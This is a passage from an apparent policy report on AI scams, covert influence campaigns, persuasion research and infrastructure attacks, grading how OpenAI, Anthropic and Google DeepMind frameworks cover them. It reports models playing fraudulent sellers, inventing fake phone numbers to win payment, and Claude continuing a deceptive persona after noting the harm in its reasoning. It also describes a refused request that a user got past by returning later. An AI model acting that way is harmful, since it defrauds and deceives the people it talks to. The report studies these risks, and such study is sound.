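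The other scam operation in the February report targeted people who had already lost money to scams. Its operators, also very likely in Cambodia, posed as at least six law firms offering to recover the lost money, and as the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, where Americans report online crime. They used ChatGPT to translate messages, write replies in the style of a lawyer, and produce fake bar association cards. They promised to charge nothing until victims got their money back, but then asked for deposits and a 15% service fee.

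Some of the evidence here comes from outside OpenAI. The FBI and at least one of the impersonated firms issued public warnings about the scam, and OpenAI's investigators found no sign that the supposed firms held state licences. The figure of thousands of dollars lost per victim again comes from the scammers themselves. Recovery scams are common. IC3 received more than 10,500 complaints about them in 2025, with estimated losses of $1.4 billion, according to ASIS International, a professional body for security managers.

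OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (July 2026) described a network near Poipet, Cambodia, that ran investment, romance, gambling and fake police schemes together. OpenAI began investigating after a tip from WhatsApp. The network used some accounts to keep records of workers' debts and fines, and some conversations referred to apparent detention and escape attempts. OpenAI doesn't know how much the network stole, and its estimate of hundreds of targets comes from the scammers' messages.

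The scams section of Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes the best-measured case, in which an app studio based in China used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to pose as most of the people users met on them. The studio advertised the service as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 AI personas talking to at least 25,000 people. The personas sent about 2.36 million messages, or roughly 170,000 a day. The studio also recruited real people, about one for every three personas, to handle live video calls and other checks that might have exposed the bots. These recruits also sent replies that another AI model had suggested.

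Anthropic's figures describe activity on its own service, so they are more reliable than anything a scammer tells a chatbot, but they don't include losses. The harm also differs from that of the Cambodian cases, because users had a quota of messages and matches and bought more with in-app coins when it ran out. Many probably lost modest sums, though some had told a persona about a serious illness or acute distress.

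The case is worrying mainly because it barely triggered the safeguards. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary companion app, and Claude stayed in character in effectively every exchange Anthropic sampled. In a few exchanges, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but continued. Anthropic banned the accounts and shared its findings with other AI companies, whose models had supplied the images and the suggested replies.

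### Experiments on AI-run scams

An experiment is needed to show whether a model is better at this work than the person it replaces, because case reports can't. The first experiments tested phishing emails. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026) cites several earlier studies, including one from 2024 in which Heiding and colleagues tested fully automated phishing on human subjects. Unlike a phishing email, which only has to get a click, a romance scam has to hold up over weeks of conversation.

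Gressel and colleagues compared how well a human operator and a language model could build trust through conversation. They told 22 participants that they would be chatting with two people over seven days, but one of the two was a language model set up to text like a person. Participants gave the model significantly higher scores on standard scales of emotional trust (p = 0.007) and complied with 46% of its requests, compared with 18% of the human's.

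The result is striking, but it comes from a small group. If both partners made a request of all 22 participants, roughly ten people complied with one and four with the other, and the p-value is for the trust scores, not compliance. The experiment also covered only the early stages of a scam. Someone who trusts a chat partner enough to do a small favour may still refuse to send his savings. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that AI scammers will remain less convincing than human ones.

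The same researchers ran romance-baiting conversations through popular safety filters, including OpenAI's moderation tool and Meta's Llama Guard 3. The filters detected none of them, probably because an affectionate message is harmless in itself, and the fraud is visible only to someone who knows who is writing and why.

Squire, who works at the security company F-Secure, studied a much smaller crime, a familiar marketplace scam in which a seller offers free furniture, asks for a delivery fee in advance and never delivers. Squire had ten current models play the seller, without any trick to get around their safeguards, and each negotiated with a copy of itself playing the buyer. The buyers were of four kinds, from credulous to guarded, and each model had 30 conversations with each kind, for a total of 1,200. The study involved no human participants or real money.

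The buyer paid in advance in 737 conversations, or 61%. Grok 4.7 refused to play the seller in all 120 of its conversations. Claude Opus 5.5 mostly stayed in the role but agreed to payment on delivery, so the buyer lost money in only 25 of the 113 conversations it played. Kimi K3 played the seller in 107 conversations and was paid in 99. Three of the buyers paid about 90% of the time. The guarded buyer, who wanted proof that the seller was a real and findable person, paid in 21% of the conversations that went ahead, but some models supplied a made-up name and phone number as proof. Kimi invented a number in 16 conversations with the guarded buyer and was paid in all 16.

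These percentages can't predict how people would behave. Squire designed the buyers to be persuadable and told them they were in a simulation. Each model also played both sides, so a high score may reflect a gullible buyer as much as a skilful seller. The seller's instructions are ambiguous too, since they don't contain the word "scam" or any statement that the furniture doesn't exist. A model could take the job for an honest but pushy sale, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 reasoned in one case that "I do intend to deliver", so the 737 payments can't all be counted as knowing frauds.

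Willingness is better measured by the 472 conversations in which the seller identified a possible scam in its reasoning or messages. In 133 of them, the seller took the money anyway. Squire could not read the reasoning of OpenAI's model, so that count excludes the model's 90 payments.

Squire's results also suggest that refusal rates are a poor measure of safety here. Opus usually protected the buyer but rarely refused outright, so it would have scored lower on a conventional test. She recommends scoring models on what happens to the other party's money instead.

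### "Evolution rather than a revolution"

Jack Stubbs, who leads OpenAI's scam investigations, describes AI's effect on scams as "very much an evolution rather than a revolution" in Fox News' *OpenAI fights back as scammers use tech to grab cash and data*. He thinks the scams are the same as ever, and translation is the misuse his team sees most often.

The cases mostly support him. Romance scams, fake investments and false promises to recover stolen money are all older than chatbots. In the Indonesian case, OpenAI concluded that the targeted advertisements, which had little to do with the quality of the AI's writing, were a key reason the scam found victims. OpenAI also estimated in 2025 that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers used it to run them, but that ratio counts uses rather than harm, and one scammer's session may reach hundreds of people.

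The experiments suggest that AI could make scams profitable that were once too small to be worth anyone's time. All 1,200 of Squire's conversations cost $18.12, counting both sides, or about 1.5 cents each. At that price, a scammer asking for $35 would cover the cost of the model if one conversation in 2,300 ended in payment, a rate far too low to support human workers. Advertisements, accounts and money laundering would add to the scammer's costs.

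Stubbs also sees only what happens on OpenAI's service. Some of the cheapest and most willing sellers in Squire's test, such as DeepSeek and GLM, are models that anyone can run on their own hardware, where no developer can monitor use or ban users. An operation that automated most of its work this way would not appear in an OpenAI threat intelligence report.

Reported scam losses in Australia rose 7.8% to A$2.18 billion in 2025 but were still 29.7% below their peak, according to the country's National Anti-Scam Centre. If AI had already transformed fraud, one might expect losses to be climbing everywhere. Police, banks and phone companies changed their methods over the same period, so the Australian figures don't show that AI had no effect, but they do suggest that defences can outweigh it. "Evolution" is a fair description of the scams that investigators have caught so far. It is a much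 weaker forecast, because scams were kept small mainly by the cost of labour, and the experiments suggest that this cost is disappearing.

### Do the losses reach the severity bar?

OpenAI's threshold for economic harm is hundreds of billions of dollars, which implies a minimum of $200 billion. California's Senate Bill 53 sets its threshold at $1 billion, but the losses must come from a single incident. Whether fraud is large enough depends on which losses one counts, and the available figures differ enormously.

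The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) counts only losses that victims report. Its report for 2025 put total losses from online crime at about $21 billion, of which fraud made up $17.7 billion (Infosecurity Magazine, *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*). The largest category IC3 recorded was investment scams, at $8.6 billion, while romance scams accounted for $929 million. Many victims never file a complaint, so surveys produce higher totals. Gallup's *Americans Lost an Estimated $68 Billion to Scams in 2025* (2026) is based on a survey of more than 5,100 adults, and its estimate is more than three times the FBI's figure.

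The largest recent estimates of scam losses come from the Global Anti-Scam Alliance, a coalition of companies, governments and consumer groups. Its 2025 report puts losses at $442 billion across 42 countries, based on a survey of 46,000 people. A year earlier, its *International Scammers Steal Over $1 Trillion in 12 Months* put the worldwide figure at $1.03 trillion. Commsrisk's *Global Scam Losses Fell 57%* notes that nobody celebrated such a fall and concludes that the measurements are worthless.

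The Global Anti-Scam Alliance's method of estimating national scam losses from surveys is fragile. *Measuring What Matters*, which explains the Alliance's more conservative approach for 2026, uses France as an example. Of 2,410 people surveyed, 129 had lost money, with an average loss of €1,573. The Alliance scales this up to 2.9 million victims and a national loss of €4.65 billion. (The published numbers multiply to €4.56 billion.) Each respondent represents about 22,500 adults, so one more person who had lost €100,000 would have added around €2.25 billion to the total. The Alliance now asks people with large losses to confirm them, which should help.

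The table applies three possible shares of AI-caused losses to each estimate and adds up all the losses in a year. The last column gives the share AI would have to cause for the total to reach $200 billion.

| Annual losses | 1% due to AI | 10% due to AI | 50% due to AI | Share needed for $200 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FBI complaints, US, 2025: $21 billion | $0.21 billion | $2.1 billion | $10.5 billion | Impossible |
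| Gallup, US, 2025: $68 billion | $0.68 billion | $6.8 billion | $34 billion | Impossible |
| Global Anti-Scam Alliance, 2025: $442 billion | $4.4 billion | $44 billion | $221 billion | 45% |
| Global Anti-Scam Alliance, 2024: $1.03 trillion | $10.3 billion | $103 billion | $515 billion | 19% |

Fraud losses caused by AI would meet OpenAI's threshold if AI were responsible for 50% of the estimated $442 billion total, but would fall well short at 10%. The FBI's figure is below the threshold even if AI caused every loss.

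Nobody knows what share of fraud losses involves AI. The FBI counted AI separately for the first time in its 2025 report, and iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports $893 million in AI-related losses from over 22,000 complaints, or about 4% of all losses. AI accounted for about 7% of investment scam losses ($632 million out of $8.6 billion). The FBI warns that the count may be too low, since victims often can't tell that AI wrote the messages. The Consumer Federation of America (2026), a consumer advocacy group, puts AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion, about seven times the FBI's total.

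But these figures count scams in which AI played some part, and many of those scams would have worked without it. Uplift includes only the extra losses that AI caused. If AI increases total losses by a proportion *u*, its share of the new total is *u*/(1 + *u*). A 10% share therefore means that AI raised losses by about 11%. The 50% column applies only if AI doubled losses, which is hard to reconcile with the Australian figures or Stubbs's account, so a current share below 10% seems more likely. Any one company's models would account for a smaller share still.

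Whether fraud meets the severity criterion also depends on the period over which damage is added up, which OpenAI's definition doesn't specify. At a 10% share of the estimated $442 billion in annual losses, the total would pass $200 billion in about four and a half years. At 1%, it would take about 45 years. Future losses could also count, because the criterion requires a plausible threat model rather than a record of past harm. If automation raised worldwide losses by 45% from the $442 billion estimate, the increase alone would be about $200 billion. The romance-baiting experiment makes such a rise conceivable but is far from showing that it will happen.

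California's $1 billion limit is easier to apply, because separate thefts aren't added together. The FBI's AI-related complaints average about $40,000 each, and even the whole year's total is less than $1 billion. If an entire operation counted as a single incident, each of the 25,000 users in Anthropic's dating-app case would have had to lose $40,000 to reach the limit. The Indonesian operation, at a generous estimate of $10,000 a day, would have taken about 270 years. A single deception of a bank or a government could in principle cost $1 billion, but nothing in these cases comes close.

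### Fraud against the five criteria

Fraud meets OpenAI's plausibility criterion more easily than any danger the company tracks, because the use of models to defraud people is already documented.

Large-scale fraud is also reasonably measurable. Researchers can test whether a model will run a scam, how often it gets paid and whether people trust it more than a human operator. Better tests would use a fixed buyer and more human participants, and neither is technically difficult. Test scores are a weaker guide to national losses, which also depend on banks, advertising rules and the police. Still, developers face a similar gap in biology, where a good score on laboratory questions is limited evidence that a model could help cause an epidemic.

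Large-scale fraud probably meets OpenAI's "net new" criterion, which allows for novelty in cost, though less clearly than a novice building a biological weapon does. The scale of the theft is not new, since scam compounds were stealing billions before they had chatbots. But with the tools of 2021, an operator could not have held thousands of convincing conversations at once for a cent or two each.

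Fraud has difficulty meeting the other two criteria together. A single theft is instantaneous but nowhere near severe. The combined losses might be severe, but they build up slowly, so fraud would meet both criteria only if it were irremediable as a whole. Gressel and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than 0.05% of perpetrators are ever caught, which is some evidence that it is. But Australia has reduced its losses without catching many scammers. On a consistent reading, fraud fails OpenAI's rule, and it would fail even if the losses were twice as large.

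This would justify leaving fraud out of the Preparedness Framework as written, but it doesn't determine how strong safeguards against fraud should be. The two companies score as follows on the seven grading questions. "None required" means the company's framework doesn't call for the step, although its staff may take it anyway.

| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Part | Part |
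| Capability threshold | None | None |
| Evaluation before release | Part, on past practice | None required |
| Required safeguard | None | None |
| Test of the safeguard | None required | None required |
| Release condition | None | None |
| Monitoring and public reporting | Full | Full |

Both companies get a part mark for their threat models because their reports describe the actors and the route to harm in detail but don't estimate the likely damage. OpenAI gets another part mark for its MakeMePay evaluation, which Squire describes as the closest forerunner of her own. In it, one model plays a con artist and tries to get money out of another model, which has been told it just received $100. OpenAI has included the results in system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, such as the one for o1 in December 2024. The test measures how well a model can talk someone into paying,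 but OpenAI doesn't have to act on any score.

Both companies are strongest on monitoring. They investigate scams, ban the accounts and publish their findings, and Anthropic openly reported how little its safeguards did in the dating-app case. Coverage of fraud is still thin at both companies, and either could release a model twice as good at running scams as its predecessor without violating its own framework.

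## Influence operations and mass persuasion

The harm from political manipulation is harder to measure than fraud losses because it mostly falls on things without a price, such as elections and the public's trust in the news. Political manipulation takes two forms that call for different safeguards. One is the covert influence operation, which OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) defines as a deceptive attempt to manipulate opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. The other is persuasion by the model itself, which changes a person's mind during a conversation, even though the person may know they are talking to a machine.

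A covert campaign needs a lot of passable text and a way to reach people, so even a mediocre model is useful. Persuasion in conversation depends much more on how good the model is, so it suits a capability threshold better. OpenAI had thresholds for persuasion until April 2025, and Google DeepMind introduced one that September.

### The category that OpenAI removed

OpenAI (2023) made persuasion one of four tracked risks in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, dated 18 December 2023. The others were cyberattacks, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI graded a model's persuasiveness by the kind of human persuasion it could match. Strong persuasion normally takes people a lot of work, such as making a polished podcast or holding a long one-to-one conversation, but a model can produce anything up to its own level at almost no cost.

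| Level in 2023 | What the model can match or do | What worried OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A low-quality article | Very little, since such articles are already common |
| Medium | An op-ed in a reputable paper, or a conversation with a randomly chosen person | A large, cheap and moderately skilled workforce for slanted journalism, election campaigns and scams |
| High | A "country-wide change agent" | Dramatic effects on elections |
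| Critical | Convincing almost anyone to act against their natural interest | Control of states, theft of secrets and interference with democracy |

OpenAI's policy allowed it to release a model only if the model scored Medium or lower with safeguards in place, and to keep developing it only if it scored High or lower. The category also included tests of deception and social engineering, so it covered some of the skills that scammers use. The levels were rough, and OpenAI called them speculative. "Country-wide change agent" is especially hard to turn into a test.

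Version 2 of the framework, from 15 April 2025, moved nuclear weapons to a research category but dropped persuasion altogether. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported the next day that OpenAI would stop assessing models for persuasion risks before release and rely on its terms of service and monitoring.

In a short note explaining the removal, OpenAI said that the framework covers only risks that meet a specific definition of severe harm. It said persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion" but did not name the criterion they fail. OpenAI also argued that many of the problems need systemic or societal solutions. As examples of its own contribution, it cited its seat on the steering committee of C2PA, a coalition that sets standards for recording where a piece of media came from, and its support for state bills on the same subject in Florida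 and California. It also pointed to its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave and prohibits using its products to manipulate political views. The company added that it restricts the use of its tools for campaigning and lobbying, and that its investigators look for influence operations.

Most of these measures address covert campaigns. A provenance record can show that a photograph of a politician came from an image generator, and an investigator can ban a propagandist's account. Neither does much to protect a person who knows they are talking to a chatbot and is persuaded by it. OpenAI's case regarding that danger rests almost entirely on the claim that persuasion falls outside its definition.

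### The critics and one defender

Several experts whom Goldman and Kahn interviewed objected to the downgrade. Oren Etzioni, who founded a group that fights manipulated media, called it a mistake given how persuasive language models were becoming. Courtney Radsch of the Brookings Institution said it ignored context, because persuasion could be far more dangerous to children, people who know little about AI, or people living under authoritarian governments. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought it would be troubling if companies gave risks a lower priority just as their models came closer to posing them.

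The most detailed reply came in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI. He accepts that society has to deal with the ordinary effects of persuasive models. But he thinks the argument fails at the top of OpenAI's old scale, because no public programme could cope with a model able to convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. He says OpenAI shouldn't be able to pass the responsibility to society even at the High level.

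Mowshowitz finds only one of the five criteria that persuasion could fail, the requirement that a harm be instantaneous or irremediable. He sees some sense in that requirement, but objects that persuasion can prevent a remedy because the people who would have to notice the problem and respond to it may be the ones the model has persuaded. He expects this to begin well below the Critical level.

The argument concerns a degree of persuasiveness that no experiment has yet demonstrated, so it is weak evidence that today's models belong in the framework but a better reason to keep testing them. Mowshowitz liked the old scale partly because it let outsiders track a model's progress. He had rated GPT-4 Turbo at about 1.5 for persuasion, on a scale from 1 (Low) to 4 (Critical). Once OpenAI stopped grading persuasion, it had no published scale on which a later model could score higher.

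He also connects the removal to the end of OpenAI's 2023 promise to keep searching for "unknown unknowns", meaning catastrophic risks not yet on its list. Version 2 no longer has such a process. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades developers' policies against a detailed checklist, gives OpenAI 0% for open-ended testing aimed at finding new kinds of risk. OpenAI's framework therefore does not require anyone to look for unexpected ways that persuasion could become dangerous.

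One safety researcher outside OpenAI, speaking anonymously to Goldman and Kahn, defended the decision. He thought terms of service were a reasonable way to handle disinformation, since persuasion is more ambiguous than a weapon and difficult to evaluate before release. He was right about the ambiguity. Goldman and Kahn cite Cornell and MIT research in which conversations with a chatbot led people to question conspiracy theories, and few would want a developer to remove that ability. His claim that persuasion is difficult to evaluate before release has held up less well.

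### Models against professional persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) compared AI with increasingly skilled people. In the first studies, AI changed attitudes more than ordinary people or elite competitive debaters did. Because winning debates is a specialised skill, the researchers also recruited 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who persuade strangers for a living and had each held a median of about 10,000 conversations over their careers.

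The canvassers shifted people's attitudes by 6.9 percentage points. AI shifted them by 5.9 points more (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 7.5), for a total of about 12.8, nearly twice the human effect. The last study measured real donations to charity, which are better evidence than questionnaire answers because they cost the person money. AI was nearly three times as effective at raising donations as the canvassers, who do this for a living.

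On OpenAI's 2023 scale, this result exceeds Medium, whose benchmark was a conversation with a randomly chosen person. No one can say whether it reaches High, because nobody has established how persuasive a country-wide change agent is. OpenAI would have had to decide under the old rule, which blocked the release of a model that scored High with safeguards in place, but version 2 does not require it to.

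The setting probably favoured the AI. Canvassers usually work by voice, often in person, but here they had to type. The people they tried to persuade had also agreed to take part in a study, whereas a voter can close the window at any time. The sample of nineteen professionals was also small, even if each held many conversations.

A change of attitude measured in a study may not become a lasting belief. Hackenburg and colleagues point to earlier field experiments in which conversations with canvassers durably changed political attitudes. To show that AI's larger effect also lasts, researchers would have to question the same people again weeks or months later. A one-off donation isn't enough evidence, because someone can give money on impulse and feel no different about the cause the next day.

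In an election, a campaign would also have difficulty reaching enough voters. Suppose 12.8 of every 100 conversations switched a vote, far more than the study claims. A campaign that got 2% of voters to talk to its chatbot would then switch about 0.26% of votes and move the margin between two candidates by about half a point. That could decide a very close race but few others, and only if the opposing campaign had no chatbot of its own.

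### Google DeepMind's threshold for harmful manipulation

Five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its safety framework, Google DeepMind added "harmful manipulation" to its own. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced a Critical Capability Level, DeepMind's term for a capability threshold, in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*. The level applies to models whose manipulative powers someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts". The change must happen over the course of interactions with the model, and it must be reasonable to expect additional harm "at severe scale" as a result.

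This wording avoids one problem with OpenAI's old category. A model that talks people out of a conspiracy theory doesn't meet the definition, because no severe harm follows. The word "systematically" also excludes a model that only occasionally persuades a gullible user. But DeepMind decides which contexts count as high stakes, and it gives no number for severe scale. The threshold also refers to interactions, so it poorly fits covert campaigns, in which most people read a post or an article and never interact with the model.

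The current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, dated 17 April 2026, treats manipulation as a misuse domain and applies the same basic procedure to it as to cyberattacks and weapons. DeepMind tests a new frontier model before its first external release, though it may skip this for low-risk releases such as a small trial. It sets an "alert threshold" below the critical level so that it can examine a model more closely before the model becomes dangerous. If a model reaches the critical level, DeepMind must make a safety case and judge the remaining risk acceptable before releasing it. In judging that risk, it may consider whether other companies already offer equally capable models with few protections. The April update also introduced a lower tier of thresholds to catch less extreme risks sooner, but it set none for manipulation.

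In September 2025, a DeepMind representative told Axios that a new set of manipulation evaluations included human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Google DeepMind (2026) described the method the following March. Researchers record each participant's attitude to a topic, then randomly assign participants to three groups. One group gets no AI, and the other two talk to a model that the researchers have steered either explicitly or less directly. Afterwards, the researchers measure attitudes again, give participants a chance to act on them, and explain the experiment. They track how readily the model tries to manipulate (propensity) and whether it succeeds (efficacy).

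*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports on tests of this kind in public policy, finance and health, with participants in Britain, the United States and India. Manipulation differed by subject and by country. How often a model tried to manipulate people did not reliably match how much it influenced them. Software can easily count the manipulative phrases in a model's answers, but that count would be a poor guide to how many people changed their minds.

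DeepMind's work shows that a developer can measure manipulation in conversation before release. It doesn't fully satisfy OpenAI's measurability criterion, because researchers can't ethically try to cause a riot or a bank run and have to infer those risks from much smaller changes in belief. The DeepMind researchers also favour a detailed profile of each model over single scores, which they call "uninterpretable". That may be better science, but the company eventually has to say whether a model has crossed its threshold. For now, it calls that threshold exploratory. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, notes that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

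### How far the covert campaigns spread

The evidence on covert campaigns is different, because developers find the campaigns on their own services and can then look for the results online. OpenAI and Anthropic both use the Breakout Scale, a six-category measure of impact published by the Brookings Institution, to rate the campaigns they find. The table shows the ratings they gave in two of their 2026 reports.

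| Category | How far the material spread | OpenAI, February 2026 | Anthropic, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | None | Tweets praising a Kenyan minister |
| Two | Several platforms, but no breakout to real communities | None | About 70 fake news sites run from France; a Malaysian election platform; a campaign aligned with an exiled Iranian opposition group |
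| Three | Several communities on several platforms | A content farm linked to Rybar, a Russian network | Iranian state propaganda bodies; a Bangladeshi fake-news operation; a campaign directed from the United Arab Emirates |
| Four | Mainstream media | Comments and articles defending an alleged cult leader in Argentina; pro-Russian articles in Africa | A Russian-run radio operation in the Central African Republic |
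| Five and Six | Broad public attention or an effect on policy | None | None |

The scale measures spread, and a high rating doesn't mean that many people saw or believed the material. The Argentine campaign defended Konstantin Rudnev after his arrest. Its Facebook posts typically got fewer than ten reactions, but OpenAI put the campaign at the low end of Category Four because some of its articles appeared in regional news outlets. The Rybar network's main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers, but the network got a lower rating because no mainstream outlet picked up its material.

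The African campaign shows how a small operation can get into newspapers. A ChatGPT user, probably in Russia, wrote long articles praising Russia and criticising Ukraine and the West. Many appeared on African news sites under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, who supposedly had a PhD from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found 53 articles with his byline and no credible evidence that he exists. The campaign did poorly on social media, where its most popular Facebook page had about 3,000 followers when Meta removed it.

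Anthropic's French case is the clearest example of an operation that published heavily but reached few readers. A digital advertising agency used Claude to write and rewrite political stories for about 70 invented news outlets. Each outlet had a matching account on X, and more than 250 fake commenters promoted them. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. It had no consistent politics and sometimes rewrote the same story with opposite political slants for different readers. Most of the articles Anthropic found drew little visible engagement.

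In the Central African Republic, by contrast, the operator already had a radio station, Radio Lengo Songo, and used Claude to turn pro-Russian talking points into scripts for its daily FM broadcasts. He also used it to draft employment contracts requiring loyalty to the president and to Russia, and to score the staff's articles to help decide whom to dismiss. Anthropic found the widest genuine reach in cases like this one, where state media or a similar broadcaster carried the material.

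### Distribution mattered more than the writing

Both companies conclude that reach depended mainly on who distributed the material. OpenAI's clearest evidence comes from the Rybar case, in which one prompt produced seven tweets. OpenAI found six of them, each on a different X account. The most popular got over 150,000 views on an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least popular got 57 views on an account with 827 followers.

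The larger account had about 725 times as many followers and got about 2,600 times as many views, so follower numbers probably explain much of the gap, though not all. Differences in writing are unlikely to explain it, since all the tweets came from the same batch. But comparing accounts can't show whether a clumsier tweet would have done as well on the large account, so we can't conclude that good writing doesn't matter.

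The cases are also a skewed sample. Developers often catch an operation while it is still being built, so some campaigns had small audiences because their accounts were closed early. A more careful campaign may never appear in a report. A refusal also doesn't necessarily stop an operation. In October 2025 ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a smear campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. About two weeks later the user returned with a progress report on what was evidently the same campaign and asked for help polishing it. According to the user's reports, the operators also ran Chinese models on their own equipment. The campaign still drew few views. The most-viewed meme that OpenAI found on the art site Pixiv had 108, and none of the YouTube videos had more than four.

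AI can also affect distribution. The Malaysian platform in Anthropic's report ran about a thousand fake accounts, and its operators used Claude to build the system that made each account act like a real person for a while before posting propaganda. The operators of one campaign described in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several social networks. So far, accounts built this way have mostly interacted with one another. If they began to attract real followers, these campaigns would start to overcome their main obstacle.

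One of Anthropic's cases combines the two dangers. People aligned with an exiled Iranian opposition group had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and copy his style. They then used Claude to hold live political conversations with his contacts, who, as far as Anthropic knows, did not know an AI was involved. The operators needed no followers or advertisements, because the contacts already trusted the man they thought they were talking to.

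Anthropic placed this operation in Category Two. That may be right for its public posts, but the Breakout Scale is unlikely to capture its private conversations, which don't spread. If persuasion moves from public posts into chats, developers could report low impact for campaigns that change many people's minds.

### Influence and persuasion against the five criteria

Both dangers easily meet OpenAI's plausibility criterion. Propaganda can incite violence, and a persuasive model could trigger a financial panic or convince people to refuse medical treatment.

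The severity criterion is harder for persuasion to meet, and it may explain the exclusion better than the criterion Mowshowitz chose. In 2023 OpenAI's stated worry about a High model was its effect on elections, but version 2 counts a manipulated election only if it also causes mass casualties or enormous economic damage. No covert campaign in these reports comes close to that. But one sufficiently severe threat model is enough to meet the criterion, and a model that met OpenAI's old definition of Critical would surely provide one. Severity is therefore a good reason to exclude the persuasion that researchers have measured so far, but not everything the old category covered.

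Researchers can measure persuasion in conversation reasonably well, though tests with human participants are slower and more expensive than automated questions. The effect of a covert campaign is much harder to test in advance because it depends so much on who distributes the content.

Covert campaigns that use AI are only partly a new threat. Governments paid people to post propaganda long before chatbots, and the Chinese operation still employs at least hundreds of staff. AI mainly lowers the cost. Chatbots that persuade people in conversation are more clearly new, because nobody using the tools of 2021 could have given each of a million people a private conversation with something more persuasive than a professional canvasser.

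Most influence campaigns can be remedied. Platforms remove accounts, journalists expose fake experts, and the people running the Takaichi operation counted almost 200 accounts lost within days. Elections are an exception because their dates are fixed, and a correction that arrives a week late may change nothing until the next vote. Mowshowitz also worries about persuasion that disables its own remedy. That harm is more speculative, but the term "irremediable" should cover it.

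Covert campaigns therefore fairly clearly don't meet OpenAI's criteria. Persuasive conversation also falls short, but only if we assume that models won't become much more persuasive than they are now, and OpenAI no longer commits to the tests that would check this. Persuasive conversation fits OpenAI's description of a research category, which is a capability that doesn't meet the criteria but could still contribute to severe harm.

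### Grades by developer

The grades cover both dangers together and follow the framework versions discussed above.

| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Part | Part | Part |
| Capability threshold | Part, in its legal framework only | None | Full |
| Evaluation before release | None required | None required | Full |
| Required safeguard | None | None | Part |
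| Test of the safeguard | None required | None required | Part |
| Release condition | None | None | Part |
| Monitoring and public reporting | Full | Full | At least part |

OpenAI would have scored much better in 2024, when it had four risk levels for persuasion and a rule against releasing a model rated above Medium. It now gets a partial mark for a threshold because its Frontier Governance Framework takes an exploratory approach to manipulation. It gets full marks for its investigations because it describes operators and methods in detail and openly acknowledges how little many of the campaigns achieved.

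Anthropic earns almost all its credit here for its reporting, which is as good as OpenAI's, though not always consistent. In its summary of trends, Anthropic says that ghost-written testimony was delivered in a live session of the UN Human Rights Council, but in its account of the case it says it can't confirm that the testimony reached its audience.

Google DeepMind is the only one of the three companies with a threshold and a commitment to test new frontier models against it. It loses marks on safeguards because it leaves their form open until a model reaches the threshold, and on release because "acceptable" risk can depend on what its competitors have already released. Its protection also mainly targets persuasion in conversation. All three companies rely mostly on catching the operators to counter the covert campaigns that investigators keep finding.

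## Attacks on critical infrastructure

Critical infrastructure means the systems a society can't do without for long, such as power grids, water supplies, hospitals and transport. Frontier developers cover attacks on it unevenly. OpenAI has capability thresholds for cyberattacks and mentions industrial systems when explaining the danger. Anthropic has no cyber threshold, but it restricts access to its strongest cyber models. Neither company has a threshold for infrastructure attacks, so their safeguards against them depend on how each company treats hacking in general.

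### Office networks and industrial controls

A utility usually has an office network for email, billing and customer records, and industrial control systems, also known as operational technology, that read sensors and operate pumps, valves, generators and switches. An intruder can steal data or lock files on the office network, but one who gets into the control systems may be able to change what the machinery does.

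Industrial equipment is hard to protect. Utilities often keep it for decades, so much of it predates modern security, and they can't easily shut down a water plant to install an update. Instead, they try to keep the equipment separate from the office network. The separation is rarely complete because managers want production data at their desks, and the link that carries the data may also let an intruder in.

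Digital attacks on infrastructure can cause physical harm. A long power cut stops heating, home medical equipment and the pumps that supply water. An attack on a hospital can hurt people without affecting any machinery, because staff who can't open records or test results have to postpone operations and turn ambulances away.

Breaking into the computers that run infrastructure doesn't automatically cause harm. Operators can often switch to manual control, and many plants have independent safety devices that shut equipment down when pressure or temperature gets too high. Someone who wants to cause casualties therefore needs to understand the physical process as well as the computers.

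### OpenAI's cyber thresholds

Under version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rates a model High if it removes bottlenecks to scaling up cyberattacks. The model could do this by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" (fairly well-defended) targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful software flaws. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

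In explaining why a Critical model is dangerous, OpenAI warns that a single actor could cause a catastrophe by hacking military or industrial systems or OpenAI's own infrastructure. The threshold itself doesn't name power, water or hospitals. These may count as "critical systems", but the framework doesn't define the term.

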